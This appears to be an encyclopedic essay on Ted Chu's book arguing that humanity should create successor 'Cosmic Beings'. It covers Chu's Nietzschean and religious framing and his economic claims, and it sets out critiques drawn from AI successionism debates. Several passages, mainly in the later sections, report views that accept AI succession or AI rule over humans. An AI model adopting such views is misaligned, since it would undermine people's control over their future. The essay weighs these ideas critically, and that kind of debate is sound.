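# Ted Chu's "Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential" (2014): argument and structure

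## The book, its author and how it is organised

*Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential: A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* is a 2014 book by the economist Ted Chu. Chu argues that humanity is a transitional species in a process that began long before it and should continue after it. He argues that humanity's highest purpose is to create its successors, which he calls Cosmic Beings. They would be far more intelligent than people, would not depend on human genes, and would spread life and mind beyond the Earth.

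Chu words this claim with some care, since it can easily sound like a dismissal of human beings. 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014), a news item on the book, quotes him as calling humanity "a noble product of the evolutionary process" and "also a means to a greater end". The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in his *Book review* (2014) for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, also reads him as saying that humankind is both an end in itself and a means to a higher evolutionary end. Zimmerman records some limits that Chu sets on the claim. Nobody can guarantee that people will manage to create Cosmic Beings, and transhumanists may be mistaken in thinking that such beings would carry cosmic evolution forward. Nor should anyone speak of them as destined to come, because the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century used talk of destiny to justify terrible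 deeds. Chu is therefore proposing a goal that he has to persuade people to adopt.

### The main terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human species. A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humans that is no longer human in its abilities or form. Some writers distinguish the transhuman from the posthuman. The philosopher Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the transhuman as an intermediate form, with traits beyond human capacities, that arises on the way to the posthuman. Chu uses the terms more loosely. In a lecture on the book, covered in 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014), he told his audience that they could call the new species transhumans or cyborgs, but that he liked to call them "CoBe", short for Cosmic Being.

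Chu defines a Cosmic Being (CoBe) as an autonomous, intelligent being that is "spontaneously adaptive" and "has a will to continuously evolve" and to push the frontier of evolution outward. Giulio Prisco quotes this definition from the book in a 2014 review for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Chu calls the CoBe "the last great invention that humans will ever need to make". By this definition, a brilliant machine that was content to serve people would not count, because it would lack the drive to evolve.

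The definition does not specify what a CoBe is made of. In *A fabricação de uma nova humanidade* ("The manufacture of a new humanity"), an interview with Junges and Gallas (2014) for the Brazilian magazine *IHU On-Line*, Chu listed several routes to a posthuman future: improving the human genome, building conscious robots, and merging human strengths with hardware and software in autonomous cyborgs. He compared this variety to the many kinds of body that natural evolution tried before more sophisticated species appeared. Zimmerman's account is narrower. He describes CoBe as "techno-posthumans" who will not be limited by the organic body, which would seem to exclude a merely improved human being. The meaning of "cosmic" is clearer. Chu told the interviewers that natural evolution fitted people to the Earth and not to the extreme conditions found elsewhere, so a species that is to live throughout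 the universe needs other bodies and minds.

Cosmic evolution means the development of the universe from matter to life to mind, seen as one process. Chu splits the human part of it into two phases. In the same interview, he calls the first phase conscious evolution 1.0. This phase is culture, which includes everything people have developed since *Homo sapiens* appeared, an event he dates to 150,000 years ago. Culture is far more flexible and powerful than natural evolution, but human nature stays the same throughout this phase and limits what culture can achieve. Conscious evolution 2.0 begins when enhanced humans or superintelligent robots remove that limit.

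The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Chu mentions it only in passing in the book, and he explained why in *What Is the Singularity?*, a March 2014 essay for the website that also carries Danaylov's interview *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (2014). The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared the human grasp of life after the Singularity to a goldfish's understanding of modern civilisation. Chu does not believe a Singularity in this sense is near, although Vinge expected it before 2030 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil around 2045. Chu argues that people make sense of strange things through metaphor, so advanced transhumans should be able to describe their world to us, just as engineers can describe nuclear power and supercomputers to hunter-gatherers. If the word means only that change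 keeps speeding up, he considers the Singularity nothing new, because evolution has been speeding up from the beginning.

The hunter-gatherer comparison is too weak for Chu's argument. Hunter-gatherers have the same kind of brain as engineers and lack only the information, whereas Vinge's goldfish lacks the brain. Chu may still be right that superintelligent beings could find some metaphor that works on human minds, but his example gives no reason to think so. His essay is also less reassuring than its tone suggests, since he introduces that possibility with the words "If the human being were kept alive as a species".

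Chu also complains that the concept of the Singularity gives people nothing to value or aim at. "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important," he writes. The weapon is technology, and he wrote the book to supply the flag. 33rd Square describes the book's goal as "ideological clarity about the posthuman future".

### Chu and the making of the book

Chu was an economic forecaster by profession. He grew up in a poor family in China, graduated from Fudan University in Shanghai and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation profile *Professor Ted Chu*, earned his doctorate in economics at Georgetown University in 1991. He became chief economist of General Motors and later of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. He was teaching economics at New York University in Abu Dhabi when the book came out in 2014, and that September he became chief economist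 of the International Finance Corporation, according to the World Bank's *Ted Chu* page.

Chu's doctoral thesis dealt with the production efficiency frontier, the most output that a producer can get from given inputs. According to the biography on Danaylov's site, the thesis foreshadowed his later interest in robotics, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. This is plausible, given how often Chu writes about frontiers and pushing them outward. Chu himself links the two careers in a passage quoted by 33rd Square. He writes that work as a chief economist taught him that "I must go beyond economics", and that "in the same way" people must now go beyond humanity. The analogy carries no weight as an argument, but it shows that Chu sees himself as someone who reached the limits of his discipline and went past them.

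According to Danaylov's notes on his conversation with Chu, a midlife crisis at the age of 29 led Chu to search for the meaning of life. According to the same notes, he survived the attacks of 11 September 2001 but lost the manuscript of his book in them. According to biographies from 2014, he had spent fifteen years on independent research into humanity's place in the universe, which suggests that he began in about 1999 and had a manuscript within about two years. The book was published more than twelve years after that manuscript was lost. As part of the same effort, Chu founded the CoBe Institute, a Michigan nonprofit named after his Cosmic Beings.

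Chu thought 2014 was a good moment for the book. In the lecture that 33rd Square covers, he said that nobody had much incentive to look for a new goal for humanity while the world economy was doing well. By 2014 the economy looked worse and machines were visibly making human skills obsolete. He also disagreed with the futurist Alvin Toffler, who had ranked the computer revolution as a "Third Wave" after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Chu cited economic indicators to argue that computers had no such effect, but gave the industrial revolution the stimulus to run for a few more decades. In his scheme, the third wave is the posthuman one, which has yet to arrive.

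### Publication and structure

Origin Press of San Rafael, California, published Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* in March 2014. The ebook listing gives its length as 486 pages. Neither that listing nor the library catalogue record for the ebook includes a table of contents, and reviewers write more about themes than chapters. The following account of the book's order is therefore based on the publisher's descriptions, Chu's remarks about particular chapters, and reviews.

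According to the publisher's short description in the ebook listing, Chu surveys human wisdom from East and West, traces evolution up to the present, explores what science may soon make possible, and addresses fears about "playing God". A longer version, which a blogger reposted under the title *About the Book* (2014), comes closer to giving the book's order. Chu first sets out an interdisciplinary and evolutionary standpoint, then examines the transhumanist project from several perspectives, and then states a goal for humanity, a "new divine covenant" under which people serve cosmic evolution by transcending their own biology. Prisco's review for IEET adds that Chu begins by asking what it will take for humanity to accept this new understanding of its "place and purpose".

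Chu has described the contents of three chapters, including chapter 4, which he has described twice. In the Singularity essay he writes that he argued there "in detail" that science is not value-free. He told Junges and Gallas that the chapter presents oneness as among the most profound things people know about the world: the universe, the Earth and humanity are each one, and it makes no sense to separate knowledge of nature from knowledge of civilisation. The two accounts fit together, because if people belong to nature as closely as Chu thinks, findings about nature may bear on how people ought to live. He needs a step like this early in the book because he later derives a duty from the history of the universe.

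In chapter 8 Chu argues against the goal of maximising human happiness. The essay on Danaylov's site summarises his argument that the goal is unattainable and also conflicts with the "will" of the universe that our species should complete its transitory role. Chu puts "will" in quotation marks, but the phrase still fits awkwardly with his warning against talk of destiny.

Chapter 12 covers the most distant future in the book. It briefly describes a civilisation able to use the energy of an entire galaxy, which astronomers call Type III on the Kardashev scale. Chu names the scenario "A Second Axial Age", after the philosopher Karl Jaspers's term for the period from about 800 to 200 BC, when many of the great religious and philosophical traditions arose. In Chu's version, Cosmic Beings have scattered so far among the stars that each group knows only the others' history, not their present. They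 live like separate tribes again, and each takes its own time to learn and evolve. The passage, which Chu quotes at length in the essay, is not fully worked out, because he allows that the travellers might move faster than light, in which case their ships could also carry current news between the groups. He calls the idea a metaphor, and it is best taken as one.

This chapter order, with the unity of nature in chapter 4, the case against happiness in chapter 8 and the distant future in chapter 12, matches the publisher's longer description. Zimmerman describes two other parts of the book without giving their chapter numbers. He reports that the longest chapter deals with perspectives, including why and how to adopt the one that would justify the effort and risk of creating CoBe. He also mentions a lengthy section in which Chu answers objections to transhumanism and concedes that the harms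 could be very significant, with social upheaval perhaps worse than that of the Industrial Revolution.

According to the IEET review, Chu says little about current results in artificial intelligence, synthetic biology or robotics, and assumes that people can build successors. He concentrates on culture, politics and religion. The San Francisco Book Review's reviewer also noticed that Chu gives no detailed account of how the change will come about. This choice has some merit, since a survey of current research would have dated quickly, but the book can do little for a reader who doubts that such beings are possible.

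Zimmerman finds three themes throughout the book: evolution, religion and the philosophy of Friedrich Nietzsche. Chu bases his claim that humanity is a passing stage on evolution. He draws on religion for motive and language, above all on Taoism and biblical monotheism, especially Christianity. He interprets God as a creative principle at work in cosmic evolution, so that people, made in God's image, honour God by creating too. He wants to reach believers and atheists, liberals and libertarians, and chooses his authorities to suit them. Zimmerman notes citations of both Mao Zedong and Ronald Reagan, and Prisco notes references to the Buddha, Jesus, Confucius and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin.

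Nietzsche features so heavily in the book that Zimmerman suggests Chu could have subtitled it "Nietzsche 2.0". According to Zimmerman, the central question is why we are here. Chu asks it taking seriously what Nietzsche called the death of God, the loss of the belief that had given European life its direction. Nietzsche held that people need goals as perspectives from which to organise their lives, which helps to explain why the chapter on perspectives is the longest. Chu replaces the Overhuman, the higher type that Nietzsche wanted a dispirited Europe to bring about, with the Cosmic Being. He sees the modern pursuit of ever more well-being as the mediocre goal of Nietzsche's "last man", who is comfortable and wants nothing beyond himself.

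## Why Chu wants a purpose higher than happiness

Chu separates the question of how to make human lives go well from the question of what human existence is for, and he thinks the second matters more. In the lecture that 33rd Square covered, he said that the aim should be "not happiness of humankind" but "to really justify human existence", by identifying humanity's "position and responsibilities in the universe". By this standard, a world of contented people could still be a failure if they did not act on those responsibilities.

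Chu still gives happiness some value. The awards listing for his book describes a future that "includes but transcends our agelong search for happiness". According to Zimmerman's review, Chu regards material, social and political progress as good in itself, but human well-being as primarily a means. The freedom and initiative that make billions of people richer also produce the science that CoBe would require. For now, someone who cared only about human welfare could agree with Chu on much, including free institutions and generous research budgets. They would disagree once the money for building successors could do more good if spent on living people, and Zimmerman's account gives no rule for deciding such cases.

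Chu's demand that humanity justify its existence is open to question. Parents do not usually think that their child must serve the universe to deserve a place in it. Anyone who views humanity the same way will not feel that it needs the higher purpose Chu proposes.

Another difficulty is that people may fail to achieve this purpose. IEET's *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* makes a similar but more tentative proposal, that people find their purpose by "playing our small part" in helping meaning to emerge from cosmic evolution, and it accepts that if people fail, life will not have been fully meaningful. Chu also concedes that nobody can guarantee CoBe. If only success justifies human existence, an asteroid strike in the next century would leave every human life so far unjustified, through no fault of the people who lived them. But if honest effort is enough, the arrival of CoBe matters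 much less than Chu suggests.

### The economic argument

Chu disagrees with Toffler because he finds the economic effects of computers too weak to count as a third wave. The ranking also fits Chu's division of human history into two phases of conscious evolution, since a computer used by humans does not change human nature.

The argument is a reasonable criticism of Toffler, though a new technology can take decades to alter growth figures, so a test made in 2014 could only be provisional. It gives much less support to Chu's own forecast of a posthuman third wave, because even if computers failed to transform the economy, it does not follow that posthumans will. Chu also measures the great epochs of history by their economic effects, which is odd for someone who thinks prosperity is mainly a means.

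His second economic claim is that human beings "are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth", as 33rd Square quotes him telling Danaylov. He said that in developing human resources "we are still at a hunter-gatherer stage". On this comparison, employers are like hunter-gatherers because they must still take human talent more or less as they find it. Nobody knows how to "produce and generate better human beings" the way farmers breed better crops. Engineers can redesign a machine every year, and as machines improve while people do not, human abilities hold back more and more of what the economy could produce. Chu complains that most economists have ignored the possibility that technology will change human nature.

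Taken literally, the remark about "better human beings" supports improving people, not replacing them. A deeper problem with the argument for replacement is that a bottleneck is an obstacle only in relation to some purpose, and the usual purpose of growth is to give people more of what they need and want. A restaurant whose customers eat slowly would gain nothing by replacing them with machines that eat faster. Chu can answer that growth does not ultimately exist for the sake of people, but this assumes the higher purpose he is trying to establish, so the bottleneck cannot count as separate evidence for it.

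According to 33rd Square, Chu also warns that people must start creating their successors now, or more efficient machines will gradually shrink the human role in the global economy. Building beings far more capable than ourselves is a strange defence against obsolescence, because it would make people obsolete sooner unless they merged with the machines, which is one of the routes Chu allows. It might still console those who could see a successor's achievements as their own, as parents sometimes do with their children's.

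Chu thinks other transhumanists cannot clearly say what their project is for. He has a point about some of them. In *Transhumanism*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, Ross (2019) argues that transhumanists want to overcome death, ignorance and pain in order to end human suffering. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, hopes to eradicate suffering through genetic engineering, which Chu would see as going further toward the wrong goal.

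The complaint is less fair to Max More, a leading transhumanist. Zimmerman (2011), in *Last Man or Overman?*, quotes a 1994 essay in which More calls humanity "a temporary stage along the evolutionary pathway" and urges people to take charge of their own progress into a posthuman stage. That is close to the position Chu took twenty years later. More's stated goal is endless expansion and progress, and it is fair to ask what the progress is for. Ross suggests that faith in overcoming every limit may be a form of nihilism. The same worry applies to Chu, who defines a CoBe by its will to keep evolving. Humanity gets its purpose from CoBe, and CoBe get theirs from further evolution, which has no stated purpose beyond itself. Zimmerman imagines that some posthumans might need to create a work of art of their own to face "the abyss of cosmic meaninglessness", which would put them in much the same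 position as the readers Chu is addressing.

### Nietzsche's last man and Overhuman

Chu takes his diagnosis of modern life from Nietzsche. As Zimmerman explains in the 2011 article, Nietzsche thought that natural science had undermined belief in the supernatural and so reduced people to clever animals on an insignificant planet. He thought science could not replace what it had destroyed, because it cannot produce values. He therefore proposed the Overhuman as a goal, a kind of artwork that might unify and revive Europe.

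In Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra presents this goal, the *Übermensch* ("Superman" in Thomas Common's translation), to a crowd in a marketplace. When they laugh at him, he tries to shame them by describing the last men, who say they "have discovered happiness". The last men keep warm, look after their digestion and take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. The crowd is delighted and shouts, "make us into these last men!"

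Chu's comparison of the last man with modern utility maximisation, which Zimmerman reports, is not exact. Nietzsche's last men no longer become rich or poor, because they find both too burdensome, whereas modern consumers go on wanting more. "Utility" in economic theory also covers whatever a person prefers, including a preference for founding a new species, so Chu must be objecting to what people want rather than to utility maximisation itself. The portrait of the last man will persuade readers who already despise comfort, but it did not persuade the marketplace crowd in Nietzsche's book, who responded to Zarathustra by asking for more comfort.

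Zimmerman expects close students of Nietzsche to object that Chu leans too heavily on the prologue, where this scene takes place and where Zarathustra calls humanity something to overcome. Zimmerman notes that Zarathustra later changes his account of the Overhuman. But the text gives Chu more support than this suggests. After the prologue, Zarathustra still complains that humanity has no goal. In the second part, he tells his followers that they could not create a god but could create the Overhuman, or at least become its "fathers and forefathers", which is very similar to what Chu asks of his readers.

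A bigger problem for Chu is eternal return, the idea that every life has already happened an infinite number of times, identical in every detail. In the 2011 article, Zimmerman describes the ability to say yes to such a life as part of the way to the Overhuman. Anyone who could do that would not need a successor to make human existence worthwhile.

It is also doubtful that Nietzsche wanted a new species. In *The Antichrist*, he writes that his problem is "not what shall replace mankind in the order of living creatures". He asks which type of human being people should deliberately bring about, and adds that this type has often appeared already, by lucky accident. The same sentence contains the remark "man is an end", but the German word *Ende* means a stopping point, not a purpose, so the remark offers little support for human dignity. Still, the passage makes it hard to cite Nietzsche in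 favour of replacing humanity.

Nietzsche was not against happiness as such, either. In the same book he defines it as the feeling that power is growing and that one has overcome a resistance. In the prologue to *Zarathustra* he imagines a person who despises their own contentment and says that happiness "should justify existence itself". Chu's lecture is worded very similarly, but Chu looks for the justification in humanity's place in the universe, whereas the person Nietzsche imagines wants a happiness great enough to provide it.

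Zimmerman's other objection is that Zarathustra asks people to remain faithful to the Earth and, by extension, to the organic body, while Chu wants them to be faithful to cosmic creativity, which will leave the human body behind. Nietzsche's text supports Zimmerman and mentions the body directly. Zarathustra urges his disciples to lead virtue "back to body and life" and give the Earth "a human meaning", and elsewhere he speaks of creating "a higher body". He also loves those who sacrifice themselves without first seeking "a reason beyond the stars", which is the kind of reason Chu's book offers.

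Chu has a partial defence. Zarathustra's enemies are preachers with "superearthly hopes", meaning hopes of heaven, and space travel is not a hope of that kind, so leaving the planet need not betray anything Nietzsche cared about. It is harder to excuse leaving the body, which, in Zimmerman's account, Chu finds fragile and blames for the craving and aggression that cause so much suffering. Zarathustra mocks people who wanted to escape the body for similar reasons, and the last men would share the wish to suffer less.

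Zimmerman replies on Chu's behalf that Chu writes of CoBe much more often than of the Overhuman, which indicates that the Overhuman is an inspiration for him and not a literal goal. Nietzsche also could not have foreseen the technology that Chu has in mind. Nietzsche himself allows such freedom, since he has Zarathustra tell his disciples that they repay a teacher badly if they always remain pupils. But if Chu takes only inspiration from Nietzsche, he cannot also claim Nietzsche's authority, and the case for CoBe has to stand without it. In the 2011 article, Zimmerman says more bluntly of transhumanists in general that it does not matter whether Nietzsche would have approved, and that his name gives them "intellectual cover and panache".

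Even if the Overhuman is only an inspiration, Nietzsche's Zarathustra says that people who want to build beyond themselves must first build themselves, whereas an engineer could help to make a CoBe without becoming any wiser or braver. Zimmerman asks why anyone should still have to suffer for such qualities if technicians could install courage and compassion directly, and he can imagine Nietzsche coming round to the idea "with an enormous laugh". He might, but a courageous machine would do nothing for the spiritual exhaustion of its builders, which was the problem Nietzsche set out to solve. The Center for the Study of World Religions (2024) sees Nietzsche's legacy in transhumanism and in the open pursuit of immortality, but finds that not all such projects match the subtlety of his vision.

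### God, the Tao and the duty to create

Zarathustra asks what there would be left to create if gods existed. Chu reverses the argument and says people should create because God does. Danaylov's notes on his conversation with Chu list "religion 2.0 and transcendental ethics" among its topics. Chu draws on the traditions of the Axial Age. According to Zimmerman, he finds that Taoism and Christianity resonate despite their obvious differences, and that both can support the dangerous venture of creating beings greater than ourselves.

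The Christian part of the argument depends on replacing the eternal, unchanging Creator of the biblical tradition with Chu's creative principle. If God is creativity, then people resemble God by being creative, and building highly intelligent successors is a way to honour God.

Christians have argued along similar lines before. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that Christ is at work in both evolution and technology (Steinhart 2008, *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*). Conservative Catholics attacked him, but he gained a large following inside and outside the Church. Some believers also welcome Chu's book. *Human Purpose & Transhuman Potential*, an entry in the Christian Transhumanist Association's online book list, credits Chu with showing how humanity understands itself as "the self-transcendent species". The association's theology includes the headings "Image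 of God" and "Creation Mandate".

Even so, Chu asks more of a believer than Teilhard did. Teilhard expected the work of Christ to perfect human biology, while Chu expects CoBe to dispense with it. A Christian can accept that God works through evolution and still believe that God also stands above creation and loves the people in it, but a creative principle cannot love anyone or answer a prayer. The believer would also have to see human beings as a stage on the way to something else, rather than as the creatures God means to save. Chu's idea of people as partners in an unfinished creation has a closer precedent in the Hermetic writings of the Renaissance, in which the divine is present in the world and works with humanity to complete it. Zimmerman identifies these writings as a source of Kurzweil's thinking.

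A Taoist would have less trouble with the theology, since the Tao is already an impersonal source of all things, but would struggle to accept the plan to redesign intelligent life. The *Daodejing*, the founding text of Taoism, warns that whoever tries to take hold of the world and act on it will ruin it, and it is hard to think of a bolder attempt. Taoist alchemists did spend centuries searching for immortality, but they wanted to transform themselves, whereas Chu wants people to make way for other beings.

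Chu draws restraint as well as encouragement from Chinese tradition. In Zimmerman's summary, the traditional Chinese recognition of human limits, together with a resistance to change, should always temper the yearning to transcend. This is sensible advice, but it has little effect unless it sometimes stops a project, and Zimmerman mentions none that Chu would give up because of it. A Taoist who agreed to the plan would have to accept that knowing one's limits can slow the creation of CoBe but never rule it out.

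Atheists have to make a different concession. Chu argues that the quest for transcendence is central to Christianity and the West, and Zimmerman notes that he uses this to challenge secular humanists who seem satisfied with humankind as it is. These humanists would have to give up that satisfaction. Atheist transhumanists did so long ago, but many dislike religious language. In his 1994 essay, More calls for "no more gods, no more faith", and the Italian transhumanist Riccardo Campa, whom Zimmerman cites, warns that the Singularity could become the basis of a new salvation religion. Steinhart advises secular transhumanists to put up with some Christianity because open hostility could hurt them politically, a reason that has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true.

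An atheist could accept Chu's doctrine without believing in anything supernatural by reading "God" as a name for cosmic evolution. But the call to honour God by creating would then be much weaker, because nobody owes honour to a process. The duty to create successors would have to come from the facts of evolution alone.

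## Humanity as a stage in evolution and the case for creating Cosmic Beings

Chu said in his 2014 lecture that people now know how to create their successors. According to 33rd Square, he expects people to do this with robotics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. In a passage quoted in Prisco's review for IEET, Chu writes that the best way to make artificial life and intelligence is "to allow them to emerge through evolution", as nature does, but much faster and with more variety. He calls this attitude "extreme nature-worshipping".

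The method would make the results hard to control, because people who breed minds can choose which candidates survive but cannot simply decide what the survivors will want. It could also be cruel. Chu describes natural selection as "exuberant creation and ruthless elimination", and Foreword Reviews' listing for the book describes the successors as "sentient beings". If the failed candidates could feel too, their makers would be destroying large numbers of sentient beings.

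Chu's view of evolution also explains why he finds the Singularity too simple. "When you look at evolutionary history, nothing is so smooth," he says in 33rd Square's news item. He distrusts the popular image of progress as an ever-steeper curve, and he expects "calamities" along with the marvels. This is a fair criticism of the curve, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's version of the Singularity, which allows for any amount of disorder on the way. Chu also relies on the curve when he reassures readers that acceleration is nothing new.

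### How a Cosmic Being differs from an enhanced human

Chu expects posthumans to want different things from humans. An enhanced human, by contrast, might live for two centuries and think faster than anyone alive today, yet still want much the same things as people do now. He told Junges and Gallas that almost everyone likes eating meat and would enjoy a house by the sea in a warm climate, which is why meat consumption rises with income and sea views are expensive. He bets that most new forms of intelligent life will have no taste for meat, so farmland could return to nature. Once free of human genes, they would also discover pleasures that people cannot imagine. Some might have stronger altruistic motives than people do, so their society might need fewer rules.

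Readers disagree about how different such beings would be from us. The San Francisco Book Review's reviewer supposed that selective human breeding would produce them, which is hard to reconcile with Chu's robots and cyborgs. Prisco objects that Chu separates humanity too sharply from what follows it, and prefers the term "Cosmic Humans". In his version, enhanced people and artificial beings with minds copied from humans blend until nobody can tell them apart, and he compares the change to a child growing up. The comparison suits a person who changes gradually and remembers the process, but not a robot that is created in a laboratory.

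The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, discusses this distinction in an October 2026 newsletter, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over but reject succession by separate machines, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Chu's list of routes includes both transformed humans and separate machines.

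It therefore matters what standing Chu gives to the people who remain human. Chu and Zimmerman describe humanity as both a means and an end, whereas the publisher's blurb for Chu's book presents the human race as perhaps "a means rather than an end". Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Humanity's disappearance after the first successful CoBe would be no loss if humanity were merely a means, like scaffolding that builders take down when the house is finished. But if humanity is also an end, people keep a claim to survive and live well after they have served their cosmic purpose.

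Chu seems to want people to keep that claim. He told Junges and Gallas that the posthuman future is not about leaving human beings behind, and that it would free them from what he calls genetic slavery. But in his essay on Danaylov's site, he writes that CoBe could keep the human species alive for infinitely less than a goldfish costs its owners today. If people are ends in themselves, their survival should not depend on how little it costs, and they should have a say in how they live, which a pet goldfish does not.

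### The argument step by step

Chu's interviews and essay, together with the reviews by Zimmerman and Prisco, suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Evolution has not ended with human beings.
2. Self-conscious life may be rare in the universe, and a disaster such as a meteor strike could wipe it out on Earth.
3. Technology can produce successors to humanity.
4. Carrying cosmic creativity forward matters more than preserving the human form.

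Chu concludes that humanity should make the creation of Cosmic Beings its goal.

Biologists would accept that evolution has not ended, but they would not infer that humanity exists for the sake of whatever comes next. The fish that first crawled onto land were ancestors of the mammals, but they did not live in order to produce them. Evolution also does not always move into new environments. Prisco reports that Chu compares humanity to a killer whale that leaps out of the water and glimpses a different world. The comparison illustrates curiosity well but is a poor image of progress, because killer whales descend from land mammals that returned to the sea.

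In an interview with Junges and Gallas, Chu describes a vast, cold, dark universe in which people have so far found life and intelligence only on Earth. Life there has grown over more than three billion years from single cells to civilisations that can send spacecraft out of the solar system. If humanity has any transcendent purpose, he says, it is to promote this growth throughout the universe.

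In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Chu's reasoning has the same gap, because the fact that life has grown does not by itself create a duty to continue that growth. Most species that ever lived have also died out, and the universe as a whole is becoming more disordered, yet nobody feels obliged to promote extinction or disorder. Chu must already think that growth is good, or he would have no reason to choose it over these other trends.

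Belonging to nature does not oblige anyone to continue whatever nature has been doing, so Chu could not base the duty on the oneness of people and nature from his fourth chapter. He himself wants people to escape the genes that nature gave them. He could instead drop the appeal to history and say that life and mind are good and that more of them would be better. Many readers would agree, but the duty to spread life and mind would then not come from evolution, from which people could learn at most how to do it.

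The danger of extinction is first of all a reason to protect the people who are already here, although it looks like a more practical reason to create Cosmic Beings. Zimmerman reports that Chu would regard the loss of self-conscious life on Earth as a cosmic tragedy if such life is rare. Astronomers have examined too little of the universe to know whether it is, but the possibility is enough to make the loss serious. Asteroid defence protects people directly, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

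Settling space would protect humanity against a wider range of disasters. Philosophy Now's *Immortality and A Galactic Future* makes a similar proposal to Chu's, with a "transcendent goal" to motivate society for decades or centuries, but its goal is for humanity itself to become spacefaring and overcome death. Chu told Junges and Gallas that he rejected sending people into space as a long-term plan because of its cost and the limits of human bodies and minds. These are good reasons not to send people to distant stars, but weaker reasons not to settle Mars, which Chu himself hopes people will reach within a few decades. A self-sufficient settlement there would be enough for humanity to survive a meteor hitting the Earth.

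The ageing Sun will eventually make Earth and its surroundings uninhabitable, and beings better suited to space might then be the only ones able to leave. But that is about a billion years away, so it is no reason to start creating them now. Creating CoBe would also add its own danger. In the essay on Danaylov's site, Chu writes that nobody can deny the existential risks that come with the Singularity. Zimmerman describes the stakes as either human extinction or the creation of CoBe, but this leaves out a future in which people survive and create no successors.

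### Whether people can build them

Chu treats the feasibility of CoBe as settled. In a passage quoted by Prisco, he argues that if mindless evolution could produce conscious minds and "Einstein-like geniuses", artificial intelligence can certainly do as much. Likewise, if something as intricate as the living cell came about by itself, a nanotechnology laboratory should be able to match it. Human minds are proof that matter can think, but not that computer chips can be conscious. Evolution also needed billions of years and a whole planet to produce Einstein, so its success doesn't indicate how soon people could succeed.

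Zimmerman was more cautious in 2014. He noted that some readers would see little chance of creating artificial intelligence at all, and thought people should have a much better idea in about 25 years. Less than half of that time has passed, and the objection is already much weaker. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, reports that many people there expect AI systems that improve themselves, each generation building the next, perhaps within a few months.

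A system like that would meet much of Chu's definition of a CoBe. It would adapt and extend its own abilities, but it might do so only because its makers had set it the task, and Chu requires a will to evolve. Because he wants to save *self-conscious* life from extinction, a CoBe would also have to be self-conscious. An AI could design better AIs and fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing. If such machines replaced humanity, the universe would lose self-conscious life, just as Chu fears it could through a meteor strike.

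### Whose value counts

Chu's argument depends mostly on the claim that cosmic creativity matters more than the human form. The journalist Sigal Samuel attacks this way of thinking in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The article is about AI successionists, who think humans should accept dying out if a more valuable AI species can take their place. Samuel asks to whom that species would be more valuable. She argues that value does not come from a cosmic vantage point but is "always value to someone", and that human beings are valuable to themselves.

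The objection is serious for Chu because the universe he wants people to serve is not someone. Chu could answer that CoBe will be someone, and that their lives will be as valuable to them as ours are to us. Samuel's principle allows for this. But CoBe would lose nothing if they were never created, and living people could lose a great deal if the attempt to create them went wrong.

Her principle also has the awkward implication that unborn human generations would lose nothing if people stopped having children. The natural reply is that people alive today care about having descendants. Some of them, including Chu, care about CoBe in a similar way, which gives them a reason to create CoBe. People who feel differently don't get a reason from this, so Chu's duty becomes only a wish that he hopes others will share.

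*why i am not a successionist*, a short online essay, also opposes succession, but for a different reason. It concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, and bases its opposition on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their families. Chu could reply that people have learned to care about strangers and other species, and he told Junges and Gallas that they should remove the mental borders between forms of life. But people can care about other forms of life without giving up their own place to them.

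Samuel accepts that people will not look the same in a thousand or a million years. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to welcome, not one that defends the human form. Chu makes his choice too easy by weighing creativity against the human form, since few people care about the form itself. They care about particular people and about having some control over their own lives, which creativity does not outweigh as easily.

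CoBe may also place no value on creativity. The philosophical study *Posthuman Life* argues that we cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world, and that they may not share our kind of morality. They might see no reason to fill the empty galaxies. Chu includes the will to evolve in his definition of a CoBe, but this does not ensure that the beings people actually create will have it.

### Consent and precaution

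Even if Chu is right, it is unclear who has the right to act on his argument. Zimmerman expects some readers to object that billions of people have not given informed consent to a project that might make their lives worse, at least for a time. Nobody obtained such consent for the railways or the internet either, and requiring it from everyone affected would stop almost any large undertaking. But Chu's project differs from these in that it aims to create a species that would succeed humanity.

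Chu told Junges and Gallas that the adventure needs everyone's participation and will benefit everyone, with the technological elite in the lead. Zimmerman thinks Chu recognises that most people will not adopt transhumanism, and so appeals in effect to scientific, industrial and financial elites. Prisco's quotations from the book support Zimmerman's reading. Chu calls it a blessing that no world government is in sight, because a few people with unusual dreams can then find a society that will let them try. He also writes that "we badly need" religious zealots, political fanatics and scientific cranks, since they keep going after repeated setbacks. That freedom is valuable, but here it would let a few enthusiasts in one permissive country decide for everybody else.

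Teslo met someone in a similar position, an employee of a large AI company who told her that he saw no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence arrived, although he did not prefer it. He sounded to her as if somebody else had already decided what humans would be for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology in favour of giving up humanity's goal-setting to AI may soon gain ground. Even if everyone voted for CoBe, later generations might have no way to reverse the decision, whereas a patient who joins a medical trial can normally leave.

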